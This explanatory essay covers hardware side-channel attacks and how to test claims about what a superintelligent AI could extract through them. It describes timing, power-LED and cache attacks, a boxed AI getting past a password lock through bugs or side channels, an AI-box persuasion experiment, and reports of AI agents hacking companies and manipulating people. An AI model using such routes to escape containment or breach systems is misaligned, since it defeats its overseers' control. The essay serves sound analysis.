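# Judging claims about what a very capable AI could learn from hardware side channels

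## How computers leak information without meaning to

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information about the data being processed. A processor takes slightly longer to process some numbers than others. It also draws more current for some instructions, and the change in current can make a component hum, a status light flicker or a wire radiate. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used such effects to recover secret keys from smart cards, phones and laptops.

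People now cite that work to support the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could read almost anything from what a machine gives off. Some versions of the claim describe things people have already done with cheap equipment, while others would require more information than the measurement contains. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary and a rough idea of why machines leak information.

### Why a secret changes the work

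Imagine a clerk in a closed office who multiplies numbers by hand. Visitors push numbers under the door on slips of paper. The clerk multiplies each one by the same secret number and locks the answers in a drawer. Each nonzero digit of the secret takes a full row of working, but for a zero the clerk just makes a mark and moves on. A visitor in the corridor with a watch can therefore tell a secret full of zeros from one without any. A visitor who can hear the clerk writing can also work out where the zeros are, because a nonzero digit makes a burst of scratching and a zero makes a single tap, and the sounds come in the same order as the digits.

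Many computers have leaked information through the physical effects of their calculations. In a simple version of the arithmetic behind RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signature, the processor goes through the secret key one binary digit at a time. It squares a number at every step and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. That multiplication takes time and makes transistors switch. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) explains that charge moving on or off a transistor's gate consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The changes in current also make parts of the power supply vibrate, sometimes audibly, and may brighten or dim a light on the same supply. A single extra multiplication can therefore affect the computer's timing, power use, sound, light and radio emission.

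Making the steps identical for every secret removes the crudest of these differences but not all of them, because the power a chip draws also depends on the values it handles. Kocher and colleagues found that these effects are smaller and measurement error sometimes swamps them, but statistical analysis of many recordings can often still reveal them.

The usual target is a cryptographic key, a secret number that an encryption or signing method combines with a message. The method is normally public, so security depends on keeping the key secret. A 256-bit key has about 10 to the power 77 possible values, far too many to try. But it takes up only 32 bytes, about as much as a few words of English text, and anyone who has it can read or forge whatever it protects.

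A leak can be very slow and still do great damage. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) describes how researchers read a login token from another customer's program on a shared server at up to 12 bits per second. At that speed, reading a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds if every bit arrived correctly. Cloudflare, which runs the service, says it has mitigated the attack.

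Attackers also use side channels to obtain information other than cryptographic keys. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, cites earlier reviews of attacks that extract a neural network's architecture or monitor which code a device is running. These targets differ considerably from a key in size and in how much an attacker must recover for the result to be useful.

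A side-channel attack targets one implementation of encryption on one machine and leaves the underlying mathematics unbroken. An attack on the mathematics doesn't depend on a particular device, and AI has recently produced one. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects beneath two new encryption standards, though the standards remain secure against it. Such mathematical progress is evidence that AI can do hard cryptography, but we can infer little from it about what a microphone next to a laptop picks up.

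### The working vocabulary

A covert channel is a leak that a program inside the machine produces on purpose. It may use the same physical effect as a side channel. Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks*, describe two processes that communicate secretly when one influences the effect and the other observes it. The sending program can make its signal strong, repeat it and add error correction, whereas the victim of a side-channel attack does none of this to help the attacker. A covert channel's speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast anyone could read a machine that isn't deliberately sending data. Researchers often publish that speed as a proxy for a side channel's strength, a habit that Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) criticise in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*.

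A fault attack causes errors in hardware instead of only observing it. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits stored in memory chips. Spreitzer and colleagues class such interference as an "active" side-channel attack, but a separate name is more useful because an attacker who can disturb a machine can do more than one who can only observe it. Exploiting an ordinary software bug is neither a fault attack nor a side-channel attack. Spreitzer and colleagues exclude cases where a program uses a bug to read another program's memory, because the program gets the data directly.

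A trace is one recording of a leaking signal during one run of the computation. Its level of detail depends first on the sampling rate, which is the number of measurements the sensor takes per second. In an example from Kocher and colleagues, a sensor sampling five million times a second records 5,000 points during a one-millisecond operation. A camera taking 60 frames a second would capture the same operation in one frame or miss it between frames.

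Each of those points mixes what the attacker wants with what the attacker does not. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the variance of the part of a measurement that depends on the secret, divided by the variance of the rest. Variance measures spread and is the square of the standard deviation. A workable ratio can be very small. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* reports timings from a 120-megahertz Pentium computer in 1996. A single multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 microseconds. The full secret-key operation, a chain of about 352 multiplications and squarings, had a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. For an attacker interested in just one multiplication, the SNR is roughly 0.003.

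A single timing at that ratio is close to useless, but repetition made up for the poor signal. With groups of 250 timings, Kocher's statistical test picked the right guess about one step of the calculation over a wrong one in 88.5 per cent of trials.

The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack needs 1,000 measurements against a device whose timings vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises that to about ten million. Kocher thought this was more than most attackers could gather, but still too thin a margin for a designer to rely on.

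A threat model is the list of what an attacker is assumed to know, reach and control. Kocher's attacker knows the input messages and the system's design, can time each operation accurately, and targets a secret that stays the same across operations. The attack does not work if the machine picks a new secret exponent each time. Every demonstration, meaning a published experiment that recovered a specific secret from a specific device, has a threat model as well as practical conditions such as the software version, the sensor, the distance and the hours of recording.

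### A sensor near the device, or a program on the chip

Side channels fall into two families. Physical side channels require a sensor near the device, such as a probe on the power line, an antenna, a microphone or a camera. Microarchitectural side channels require only permission to run a program on the same chip and a sufficiently fine clock. The microarchitecture is the internal machinery that lets a processor run fast, and programs share much of it, typically including the cache, a small store of recently used data. When another program's data pushes the attacker's data out of the cache, the attacker's next read takes longer, and from such delays the attacker can infer something about what the other program was doing.

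Physical and microarchitectural attacks have different limits. A physical signal fades with distance, and shielding weakens it. Distance does not limit a microarchitectural attacker, who may rent space on a cloud server from another continent, but the attack depends heavily on the exact processor and the activity of other programs. Fayolle and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously sensitive to experimental conditions". A new processor generation can stop one from working, and results from a controlled laboratory setup cannot be meaningfully compared with results from a busy cloud. The researchers checked 83 attack papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for 19 kinds of flaw in performance measurement and found an average of 5.72 per paper. They criticize the benchmarks but do not suggest that the leaks are imaginary. Still, a reported attack speed describes one setup and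 may not hold on a different machine.

People making claims about AI tend to conflate microarchitectural and physical side channels, since both are called "side channels" and both can be used to steal a key. An AI system is a program on a chip, which suggests the microarchitectural kind, but people also connect AI systems to cameras and microphones, which suggests the physical kind. The distinction is even less clear on phones, where a program can read a physical effect without anyone bringing equipment near the device. Spreitzer and colleagues describe apps that infer what someone types from the phone's motion sensor, and others that infer a user's location from power-consumption figures the operating system makes available.

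Confusing the two families of side channel is misleading when a claim combines the convenient features of each. Suppose someone argues that an AI on a rented server could pick up its neighbours' keys from the electrical hum of the building, and cites cache attacks as proof. Cache attacks show what a program can learn through shared parts of a processor, but picking up the hum requires a sensor, and they haven't shown that the AI has one.

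### From stopwatches to cameras

The public history of key theft through side channels begins with the timing attack that Kocher announced in December 1995, in a message headed *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* (1995), and published in full in 1996. In June 1998, Kocher (1998) told a mailing list that his company had tried its new power analysis on a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable. By the following year, he and his colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Public work on electromagnetic emission began in the same period, although the US government had long been spending heavily on TEMPEST, a classified programme to stop sensitive information from escaping that way. Cache attacks reached shared cloud machines in the 2000s, and attacks through smartphone sensors appeared from around 2010. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer released their work on extracting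 RSA keys from the sound of a computer in 2013 and presented it at a conference in 2014. Most recently, in 2023 and 2024, researchers recovered keys from the flicker of a device's power light, as Nassi recounts in *Extracting Secret Keys from a Device's Power LED Using COTS Video Cameras*.

### Two ways to get it wrong

This history should worry anyone inclined to call a leak impossible because they cannot see how it would work. Kocher's 1996 paper describes how an attacker can recover a whole secret key by timing a machine's computations on many messages. A sensible engineer might have expected timing to reveal only something crude about the key, such as how many of its binary digits are 1, and for a single total time that is right. Kocher calculated that for a 56-bit key of the old DES standard, this count gives an attacker just under 4 bits of information on average, which leaves nearly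 all the work still to do. Timing many messages can reveal the rest because each message exercises the key in a slightly different way.

The opposite error is to call a leak possible because the actor is very clever. The same paper describes a defence, called blinding, that shows why this is wrong. The machine multiplies each incoming message by a fresh random number before the secret operation and corrects the result afterwards. An attacker can still time every operation, but no longer knows what number went into it, and so cannot match the timings against predictions. On Kocher's analysis, the most the attacker can still learn is the general spread of times, which reveals roughly how many 1s the key contains and leaves an astronomical number of keys that fit equally well. A more intelligent attacker would still lack the input, but might find some other route. Kocher warned that blinding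 does not prove a machine safe, since a badly or maliciously designed one could still leak its key through the pattern of its timings. Anyone who claims that an AI could exploit such a flaw has to say what the flaw is, or at least why the machine is likely to have one.

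## Turning "the AI could do it" into a claim that can be checked

In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for about two decades, was drafting a book on the subject. He discarded a dialogue set on a quiz show, in which two contestants guess what a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could do. Soberskeptic doubts nearly everything, while Oldhand thinks like a computer-security expert and expects most defences to fail.

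Three of the six questions concern hardware. The host asks whether a superintelligence could read a device's secret key from its power light, write to memory despite a mathematical proof that its program never touches it, or send data out of a computer stripped of its network hardware. The host answers yes to all three, each time citing something people have already done. For the computer without network hardware, the evidence is a covert channel that needed a compromised phone nearby to pick up the signal.

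Oldhand explains the point towards the end. When something sounds hard and people can't think of a method, they conclude with great confidence that it is impossible, and Yudkowsky wants to break that habit. His hardware examples show what clever humans managed from a poor starting position. Oldhand adds that a superintelligence would be a "qualitatively different story", but the examples aren't evidence for that claim.

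The quiz works as a warning against quick denials. Soberskeptic dismisses the power-light attack because it is hard to see how it would work, but researchers had already done it. However, Yudkowsky chose hardware questions for which someone had a successful result, so we can't use the list to estimate how often an impossible-sounding attack turns out to be possible. By the question about the stripped computer, Soberskeptic has noticed the pattern and is guessing what a quiz host would want. Oldhand replies that real life works the same way, which may be true, but a list of successes is poor evidence for it.

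Oldhand also gives one firm no, to crossing astronomical distances much faster than light. Oldhand says even a superintelligence couldn't do it, because physics forbids it and the sky looks empty. If such travel were possible, some species would have spread everywhere long ago. Several readers objected that an empty sky proves little if life almost never begins. Yudkowsky answers that if life were that rare, we should expect to find ourselves in an older universe. One reader replied that the age of the universe can't settle three unknowns at once: whether aliens exist, whether they spread and how fast anyone can travel. That is a good objection, and it means the case against such travel rests mostly on physics. Still, Oldhand's answer shows that Yudkowsky isn't arguing that a superintelligence can do anything at all.

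Another reader objected to the last question, about persuasion, which cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk people into letting it out. He never released the transcripts. The reader thought it presumptuous to set this beside Rowhammer, the bit-flipping attack on memory chips, which would be far less notorious if its discoverers had only argued that it was possible. The objection doesn't apply to the hardware examples, because they rest on published experiments. The memory chips were just as vulnerable before anyone published, so the lack of a demonstration should make us less confident that an attack works, but it doesn't show that the attack fails.

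### Four meanings of "could"

Suppose someone says that an AI could steal an encryption key by listening to a computer. They might mean any of these:

- Physics allows it. Nothing in the laws of nature stops the key from affecting the sound.
- The signal contains it. The recording holds enough information to tell the right key from the wrong ones.
- A feasible computation recovers it. Some method gets from the recording to the key with the computing power and time available.
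- The attacker can achieve it in the actual situation, with the microphone, access and time they really have.

Each of these requires the ones above it, so an argument that physics allows an attack leaves most of them unproven. If the signal doesn't contain the key, that attack fails, though the key might still be obtained by other means.

Having enough information to determine an answer is different from being able to compute it. An RSA public key, which anyone may see, completely determines the matching secret key, but RSA relies on the calculation taking too long to carry out. Even a perfect recording of the public key is therefore useless to a thief trying to find the secret key.

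*Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons*, an essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, uses the example of a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED, for instance. Physicists know the equation that governs it, but for a salt crystal with 28 electrons, storing the exact solution on even a coarse grid of ten points in each direction would take about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the universe.

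So physicists use approximations. In titotal's illustration, a supercomputer with 128 processor cores does the calculation for 100 electrons in one minute with a rough method and in 100 minutes with a more accurate one. For 10,000 electrons, the rough method takes about two years and the more accurate one takes about 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method gets the band gap of diamond wrong by 8 per cent.

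These figures describe known methods, and someone may find a better one. A reader of titotal's essay pointed out that results about computational difficulty usually concern how the work grows across a whole class of problems, so a particular case may be easy because of some regularity in it. Claiming that nobody could compute something is therefore riskier than claiming that the recording doesn't contain it, because a new algorithm can make a computation feasible but can't add information to the recording.

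People also say "could" when they mean only that they don't know. One reader of the quiz couldn't rule out that a superintelligence could turn a person's cells into controllable machinery by showing that person the right images. The reader was honestly reporting uncertainty, which gives others no reason to think this can happen and shouldn't count as evidence for any of the four claims.

### Filling in the blanks

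Once it is clear what "could" means, most claims about side channels are still too vague to test. A checkable claim has to give:

- the secret, including its length and how much of it the attacker must recover;
- the device, down to the model and preferably the chip;
- the software and its version, including any countermeasures such as blinding;
- the access, for example whether the attacker can run a program on the machine, send it messages or only observe it;
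- the sensor, and how it came to be there;
- the distance, and anything in between;
- the time, both for recording and for the calculation afterwards;
- the success rate, and over how many attempts.

People often leave out the success rate, and without it a claim can be trivially true. For example, anyone could guess a password on the first attempt, but if it is ten characters picked at random from 26 letters and ten digits, the chance is about one in 3.7 quadrillion.

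The claim also needs a quantifier, such as "some device", "many devices" or "any device". One good demonstration proves that some device is vulnerable. Showing that many devices are vulnerable requires a survey, or a reason to think they share the weakness, such as a common component. A claim about any device is usually false, because it includes machines that are switched off and machines that never use the key while the attacker is recording.

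The quiz shows how easily a claim about a random device can turn into a claim about many devices. Oldhand gives a ten per cent probability that a superintelligence could read the key of a randomly selected device through its power light. The host then says it can definitely do this to "many current electronic devices", and cites one published study. These statements are compatible, but they would worry different people. If one device in ten were vulnerable, the owner of a single device would probably be safe, but a thief who could choose among a thousand could expect to find about a hundred targets.

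Oldhand's ten per cent is also ambiguous. It could mean that a tenth of devices are vulnerable, or that there is a one in ten chance that the attack works on nearly all of them. In the second case, the thief with a thousand devices to choose from would most likely find hardly any that are vulnerable. Anyone who puts a probability on a claim like this should say which they mean.

The claim that a superintelligent AI could steal encryption keys just by listening to a computer is vague. The table turns it into four precise claims, one for each meaning of "could". The details are invented, and any of the four claims might be false.

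| Meaning of "could" | Precise claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics allows it | When a laptop of model L signs a message, the sound one metre away varies with its 256-bit key. | Laboratory measurements, with better instruments than an attacker would have |
| The signal contains it | An hour of sound from a phone microphone at one metre, while the laptop signs repeatedly with software version V, is enough to single out the key. | A calculation from the sampling rate, the noise and the number of signatures |
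| A feasible computation recovers it | From such a recording, 1,000 hours on one processor yield the right key in at least nine cases out of ten. | A trial on recordings whose keys the testers know |
| The attacker can achieve it in the actual situation | An AI that controls only a phone already in the room gets the key of at least half of such laptops within a month of ordinary office use. | A trial in working offices, with the usual noise and the usual amount of signing |

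Two people who disagree about the vague claim may agree about most of the table. Someone who knows signal processing may accept that the recording contains the key but doubt that an office laptop signs often enough to produce such a recording. Somebody can check that by counting how often office laptops sign.

### A demonstration is a floor

We can already learn something from published attacks about the least a superintelligence could do. Soberskeptic's opening claim in the quiz, that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do before observing one, is therefore too pessimistic.

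Suppose researchers have recovered a particular key from a particular device. Their experiment shows that, for that device and setting, recovery is possible in all four senses of "could". A more capable actor with the same equipment, access and time could do at least as well, if only by following the published method, so the demonstration sets a lower bound on what that actor could do.

The argument depends on the conditions staying the same. The AI must be more capable at everything the researchers did, and some of that was probably physical work, such as placing a probe, aiming a camera or getting into the room. An AI that reasons better than the whole team but can't move a camera does not meet the conditions. The target can also change after the experiment. Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack that read a login token from a neighbouring program, so we can no longer use that experiment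 to establish the least an attacker could do to the current service.

An experimental result should normally carry over to easier conditions. If an attack works at two metres with an hour of recording, it should normally work at one metre with two hours. Applying the result to harder conditions is a guess, since the researchers may have stopped at two metres because the attack no longer worked at three. With a different chip or program, it may be unclear whether the attack has become easier or harder, and the experiment then provides little evidence until someone works out why the attack succeeded.

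Examples from nature can also set a floor on what an AI could do, though a weaker one. Oldhand says the smallest solar-powered factory that can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials would be less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Oldhand's evidence is that small algae cells are not much bigger and can copy themselves, which Oldhand thinks takes about six hours. The algae show that physics allows such a factory at nearly that size, but not that anyone could design one, since evolution produced them by a very long process of trial and error. A human demonstration is better evidence because it shows that somebody worked out how to do it.

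Published attacks don't set an upper limit on what is possible. If the best one works at two metres, three metres may be impossible, or the researchers may have run out of time or had a cheap microphone.

### Guessing a password from a chat log

The essay by titotal also contains a thought experiment. An employee of an AI company sets a password of at most ten characters on a lock that keeps an AI off the internet, then chats with the AI for a week. Given only the chat log and a month of computing time, could the AI guess the password on its first attempt?

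As titotal grants, no law of physics rules out inferring the password from the employee's remarks, and the AI could do much better than guess blindly. It could start from lists of leaked passwords, which would make something like "Visthebest1" likelier than a random string. Signs that the employee is a native English speaker would then make English words likelier. To narrow the options further, though, the AI would have to work out how likely the employee was to make each remark given each possible password, which would require a model of the employee's brain.

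In a deliberately crude calculation, titotal treats the brain as 100 billion neurons that are each either on or off, and assumes that one per cent of them differ from a standard template. That leaves 2 to the power of a billion possible states, far too many to simulate. The AI would also have to allow for everything else that might have shaped a remark, such as the weather or an argument with the boss.

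The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because learning something about a person doesn't require going through every possible brain. titotal accepts that an AI could make good guesses about someone's age, native language and education from a week of chat. A simplified model might get further than titotal expects.

But titotal has a better example. Suppose the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents adopted the cat from someone else, so the name depends on the taste of a near-stranger twenty years ago. Unless the name came up in the chat, the log contains almost no information about it. Unlimited computation would hardly help here, although titotal presents the whole case as one about the limits of computation. The AI might get lucky by guessing a popular cat name, but it wouldn't have even that advantage if the password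 were a random string generated by a machine.

In reply, a reader objected that the argument depended heavily on the words "using my chatlog alone". Computer systems are full of bugs, the reader said, and an AI trying to get past the lock would look for a bug instead of modelling the employee. The reader argued that proving a task infeasible under a restricted model only means that the AI has to use something the model leaves out. The main example was side channels, which can get round even encryption that is provably secure on paper.

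Titotal partly agreed, saying that hacking was the smarter approach and that the password was only meant to illustrate a task an AI might want to do but be unable to. But titotal also saw a danger in the reply. Someone might claim that an AI in a box could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by creating a burst of gamma rays. If a physicist shows that this is absurd, and the person answers that the AI is much smarter than us and would think of something else, then no evidence could ever count against the claim.

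They are arguing about different claims, and each is largely right about their own. The cat example shows that greater intelligence can't find an answer in evidence that doesn't contain it, but this doesn't make the lock safe. The reader's reply shows that closing off one route leaves others to check. The long record of bugs in real systems makes it likely that an ordinary computer has some, but not that this lock has one or that the AI could find it. The reader conceded that people can often find a flaw only when they have the program's code, though an AI would probably have seen the code of many similar systems in training. That argument is easier to check because it specifies what the AI has access to.

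How much weight to give unknown routes depends on the decision. An engineer deciding whether to trust the lock should assume that an attacker will try things nobody has listed. Someone who claims that a particular attack will work has to describe the route or provide some record of how often such routes are found.

Side-channel claims often change halfway through an argument. Someone says that an AI could read a key from the sound of a laptop and, when challenged about the microphone, answers that it would get the key somehow. The second claim may be true. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, describes AI agents that began hacking other companies in July 2026, and a similar incident in which an AI manipulated people. Those events are good evidence that AI systems can get into places where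 they shouldn't be, but they aren't evidence of how much information about a key a laptop's sound contains.

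## Reading a demonstration: a key recovered from a power light

The power-light question in Yudkowsky's quiz rests on a real experiment, but the host leaves out most of the conditions it depended on.

In the 2023 preprint *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, Nassi, Iluz and colleagues describe recovering two keys. One was a 256-bit key from a smart card, used for ECDSA, a common method of signing messages. The researchers filmed the card reader's power light with an internet-connected security camera 16 metres away. According to their project website, they filmed it through double glass.

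The other was a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8, used for SIKE, a method that lets two computers agree on a shared secret. The researchers used an iPhone 13 Pro Max to film the power light of speakers connected to the same USB hub as the Galaxy while it charged. The peer-reviewed version, *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, 2024), reports the same two results.

### How a camera beats its own frame rate

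In many devices the power light is connected directly to the circuit's power line, with nothing to smooth the supply, so the light changes slightly when the processor draws more or less current. Soberskeptic, the quiz's doubter, says a camera shouldn't be able to use these changes because they would be too small to pick up and too fast for a camera that takes 60 frames a second.

Both objections are sensible, but both were wrong for these devices. Ordinary video records each colour in each pixel at one of 256 levels, and Nassi and colleagues found this fine enough to distinguish a processor doing cryptography from one that isn't. Averaging many pixels also removes much of the noise.

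Most cameras can sample a light faster than their frame rate because they read the sensor one row at a time, each slightly later than the last. In an ordinary scene this adds little, because each row shows a different part of the picture. But when the light fills the whole frame, every row records the same light, so a single frame becomes a long series of measurements. On the iPhone, this raised the sampling rate from 60 to about 60,000 measurements a second.

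That rate applies only while the camera is reading rows. In the researchers' test with a Samsung phone, reading took 9.75 milliseconds of each 16.7-millisecond frame. The camera recorded nothing for the rest, about 41 per cent of the time. When the flicker was faint, as it usually is with a plain on/off light, the researchers mostly averaged each whole frame into one number, which reduces the noise but loses the extra speed.

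Even 60,000 measurements a second is slow for this field. In Kocher and colleagues' example, a one-millisecond operation gave 5,000 points. At the iPhone's rate, it would give about 60. That is too few to follow the individual steps of a calculation, but it can show when the calculation starts and stops. Nassi and colleagues explain that they used the light to measure how long the calculation took.

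### The two older flaws

Timing a calculation can reveal a secret only if the time it takes depends on that secret. In both experiments it did, because of flaws that other researchers had already published.

The card had a flaw called Minerva. Each time a card signs a message with ECDSA, it picks a fresh random number that must stay secret. In *Minerva*, Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues found that some cards and programs sign faster when this number is shorter. About half of these numbers have the full length in binary digits, a quarter are one digit shorter, and roughly one in 128 is at least seven digits shorter. An unusually fast signature therefore shows that its random number starts with several zeros when written at full length.

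This is very little to learn from one signature. But every signature uses the same private key, and a known mathematical technique can combine many such hints to recover the key. Jancar and colleagues needed 2,100 signatures from an Athena IDProtect card. The whole attack took about 30 minutes with an ordinary card reader and a laptop.

The flaw was avoidable. The maker had apparently built the card on a software toolkit that offered a secure and a fast version of the signing function, and the toolkit's documentation warned against using the fast one for secure data. Jancar and colleagues suspected that the card used the fast version anyway, and the vendor confirmed this. The card also had a US government security certificate, but the certification scheme didn't require laboratories to test for side channels. The team found no leak in most of what it tested, including nine software libraries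 and eleven other cards, but warns that it may have missed some configurations.

The phone's flaw was Hertzbleed, which a different group announced in June 2022. Modern processors adjust their speed according to their power use, which depends partly on the data they are processing. A program written to take the same number of steps for every secret can therefore still take different amounts of time, as the group explains on its website, *Hertzbleed Attack*. The group sent specially chosen messages to SIKE software of this kind and extracted full keys over a network. Cloudflare and Microsoft then changed their SIKE software to block the attack.

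Nassi and colleagues say on their website that the vulnerabilities originate in the cryptographic software and that the power light only makes them visible. To stop both attacks, they advise using the latest versions of that software. Updating is easier on a phone than on a card. Jancar and colleagues tell owners of a vulnerable card that they probably can't fix it themselves, because the flaw is in firmware they can't access.

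The camera was still important because it lets an attacker using Minerva get good enough timings without taking over the computer attached to the card reader, which would previously have been necessary.

### What else had to be true

The two experiments had different conditions, and they are easy to mix up.

| | Smart card | Galaxy S8 |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 256-bit, for signing | 378-bit, for agreeing on a shared secret |
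| Flaw in the software | Minerva | Hertzbleed |
| Light | On the card reader, changing colour as the reader works | On speakers sharing a USB hub with the phone |
| Camera | Security camera with optical zoom, 16 metres away | iPhone 13 Pro Max, fairly close |
| What the older attack needs besides timings | The signatures, and the messages they sign | A way to send the phone chosen messages |

The conditions in the last row are the easiest to overlook. A film of a blinking light shows how long each operation took, but neither older attack can find a key from timings alone. The attacker also needs the signatures in one case and a way to send messages to the device in the other. Signatures are often public and many devices accept messages from strangers, so these conditions may be easy to meet, but someone who only walks past with a camera doesn't meet them.

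The remote attack also needs a light that changes colour when the device does something. Nassi and colleagues distinguish these lights, which are very common on card readers, from ordinary on/off lights, whose brightness changes too slightly for anyone to see. They assume a colour-changing light whenever the attacker films through a hijacked security camera, and for an ordinary light they assume that the attacker is in the room with a phone. They consider a hijacked camera a fair assumption because criminals have taken over many badly secured ones. An AI that could break into such a camera would be in the same position as the attacker in the card experiment. To repeat the phone experiment, it would need a camera close to the speakers.

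*Hackers can steal cryptographic keys by video-recording power LEDs 60 feet away*, a June 2023 Ars Technica article that the researchers' university, Ben-Gurion, reposted, lists other conditions for the attack. The camera had to film the card reader for 65 minutes while the card kept signing. The room lights had to be off at the full distance but could stay on when the camera was about six feet away.

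The attack needs 65 minutes of continuous signing, which rules it out where people hold a card in the reader only briefly, as they do at a door. Root (2023), on the blog of the security company Kaspersky, imagines intruders using a building's cameras to film the card reader on a secure door, then copying an employee's card. Root thinks this is unlikely to happen soon because the attack is so complex, but doesn't mention how long it takes.

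A card left in a reader on a desk is a better target, especially if the attacker can trigger automatic signatures by sending messages to the computer. All six card readers that leaked in the study were sold on Amazon and worked with US military identity cards. Sellers advertised four of them with the words "DOD", "military" or both. According to the article, staff often use such readers to log in from outside military sites. The researchers didn't test any readers used in high-security settings.

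### What changed in the retelling

The quiz gets the basic fact right, and the host mentions that the device must use its key for about an hour. However, the host's answer combines two experiments into an attack that nobody carried out. The question is about a device that signs messages, but the host answers with the phone experiment. SIKE doesn't sign messages, so the smart card would have been the relevant case. The host then describes an attacker working over the internet, as in the card experiment, and adds the hour of use, which Ars Technica gives for the card reader.

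The camera scanned as usual, and the iPhone took about 60,000 measurements a second. The host also wrongly says that an attacker can make the camera look at one place instead of scanning, and so take "millions" of measurements a second, which is at least 33 times the iPhone's actual rate.

That error doesn't affect the two published results, since 60,000 measurements a second was enough for them, but it matters to anyone who uses the quiz to judge a different attack. A processor running at one billion cycles a second completes nearly 17,000 cycles between measurements at that rate, compared with 500 at two million measurements a second. Some attacks that rely on measuring short stretches of a calculation would look far more plausible at the higher rate.

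More seriously, the host never mentions that the software was flawed. The researchers showed that power lights reveal timing, which is enough to recover a key when the software already leaks its secrets through timing. Leaving out the flaw makes it seem that power lights reveal keys by themselves.

This affects the host's claim about "many current electronic devices". Nassi and colleagues list at least six card readers, from five manufacturers, and one phone. A reader with a leaky light reveals a key only if the card inside it has vulnerable software. "Many" could still be right if it means individual units, because card readers sell in quantity and Jancar and colleagues believe three other products share the Athena card's faulty component. But the camera experiments can't show how many vulnerable cards are still in use.

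Other retellings also changed details, including the distance. The preprint gives it as 16 metres, or about 52 feet. Ars Technica gives 60 feet, and Root gives 60 metres, probably by mistaking feet for metres. Root's figure is nearly four times the preprint's. Schneier on Security's *Power LED Side-Channel Attack* (2023) is hardly longer but does better, because it quotes the article's description of the attack and then its limitations.

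### A key that needed no camera

The phone result has another weakness as evidence about current devices, because SIKE no longer protects anything. In July 2022, almost a year before the camera preprint, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to calculate a SIKE secret key from the matching public key. For the version with the largest keys, their program took 20 hours and 37 minutes on a single processor core, according to a mailing-list discussion, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022).

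SIKE had been a serious candidate to become a US encryption standard. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) records that SIKE's designers accepted the break and that NIST, the US standards agency, dropped SIKE. Samsung told Ars Technica that its devices don't use SIKE, so a Galaxy S8 would have had a SIKE key to steal only if someone had added software that used one.

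So by 2023, a thief could already have recovered that key from the public key with a day of computing. The experiment therefore added no new threat to phone owners, but it remains good evidence that a phone's calculations can affect the light on a neighbouring pair of speakers strongly enough for a camera to time the calculations.

The attack that broke SIKE also shows how suddenly a new algorithm can make a calculation feasible. Experts had studied the method behind SIKE for about a decade before anyone found a fast way to recover the secret key.

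### What the doubters missed

Soberskeptic's "obviously not" is still wrong despite these limitations, though most people would probably have said the same. Even specialists were impressed. Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, told Ars Technica that, even with its limitations, "it is still impressive that the attack works at all". Daniel Gruss, who has helped discover several attacks on processors, pointed out that power analysis used to require equipment attached to the target, which made it unrealistic in many settings. He thinks attacks through software or a camera change that considerably.

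Even Oldhand hadn't expected the speakers. But Oldhand's estimate of ten per cent for a randomly chosen device is much more careful than the host's claim, and the experiments are compatible with it.

Nassi and colleagues say that devices beyond the seven on the list are "most likely" vulnerable too, and there are good reasons to expect this. In a related paper, *Optical Cryptanalysis* (2023), Nassi, Vayner and colleagues recovered keys from the power lights of several consumer devices with a dedicated light sensor instead of a camera. There are related software flaws as well. Jancar and colleagues' website now also lists a 2024 vulnerability in GnuTLS, another widely used library. The Hertzbleed researchers have shown that their effect also applies to methods other than SIKE, including ECDSA.

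Cameras are improving too, and Nassi and colleagues expect this to expose more devices. When they wrote, some phones could record 1,024 levels of each colour instead of 256, and one professional camera had a shutter speed of 1/180,000 of a second, about three times as fast as the iPhone's sampling. Security cameras were on sale with 36-times zoom, compared with the 25-times zoom the researchers used. If filling the frame with the power light were the only difficulty, the stronger zoom would extend the range from 16 metres to about 23.

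These gains help an attacker, but the attack still needs flawed software. With a better camera, an attacker could detect smaller timing differences and exploit flaws that are too slight to use today. Manufacturers could hide much of the flicker at little cost by adding a capacitor to smooth the power supply to the light, and owners can cover the light with opaque tape.

### Questions to ask of an attack paper

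The same questions are worth asking of any published attack, preferably with the paper itself open instead of a retelling.

- **What did the researchers recover?** A full key is different from part of one, and both differ from a sign that some information leaks.
- **What did the sensor measure?** Here it was the length of an operation. An attack that needs only durations can work with a much slower sensor than one that needs to see each step.
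- **What did the attacker have besides the measurement?** Signatures, chosen messages, a copy of the device to practise on or control of a nearby machine may matter as much as the sensor.
- **Which flaw did the attack use, and who can fix it?** If a software update removes the flaw, find out how many devices have received it. If nobody can update the device, the flaw lasts as long as the device does.
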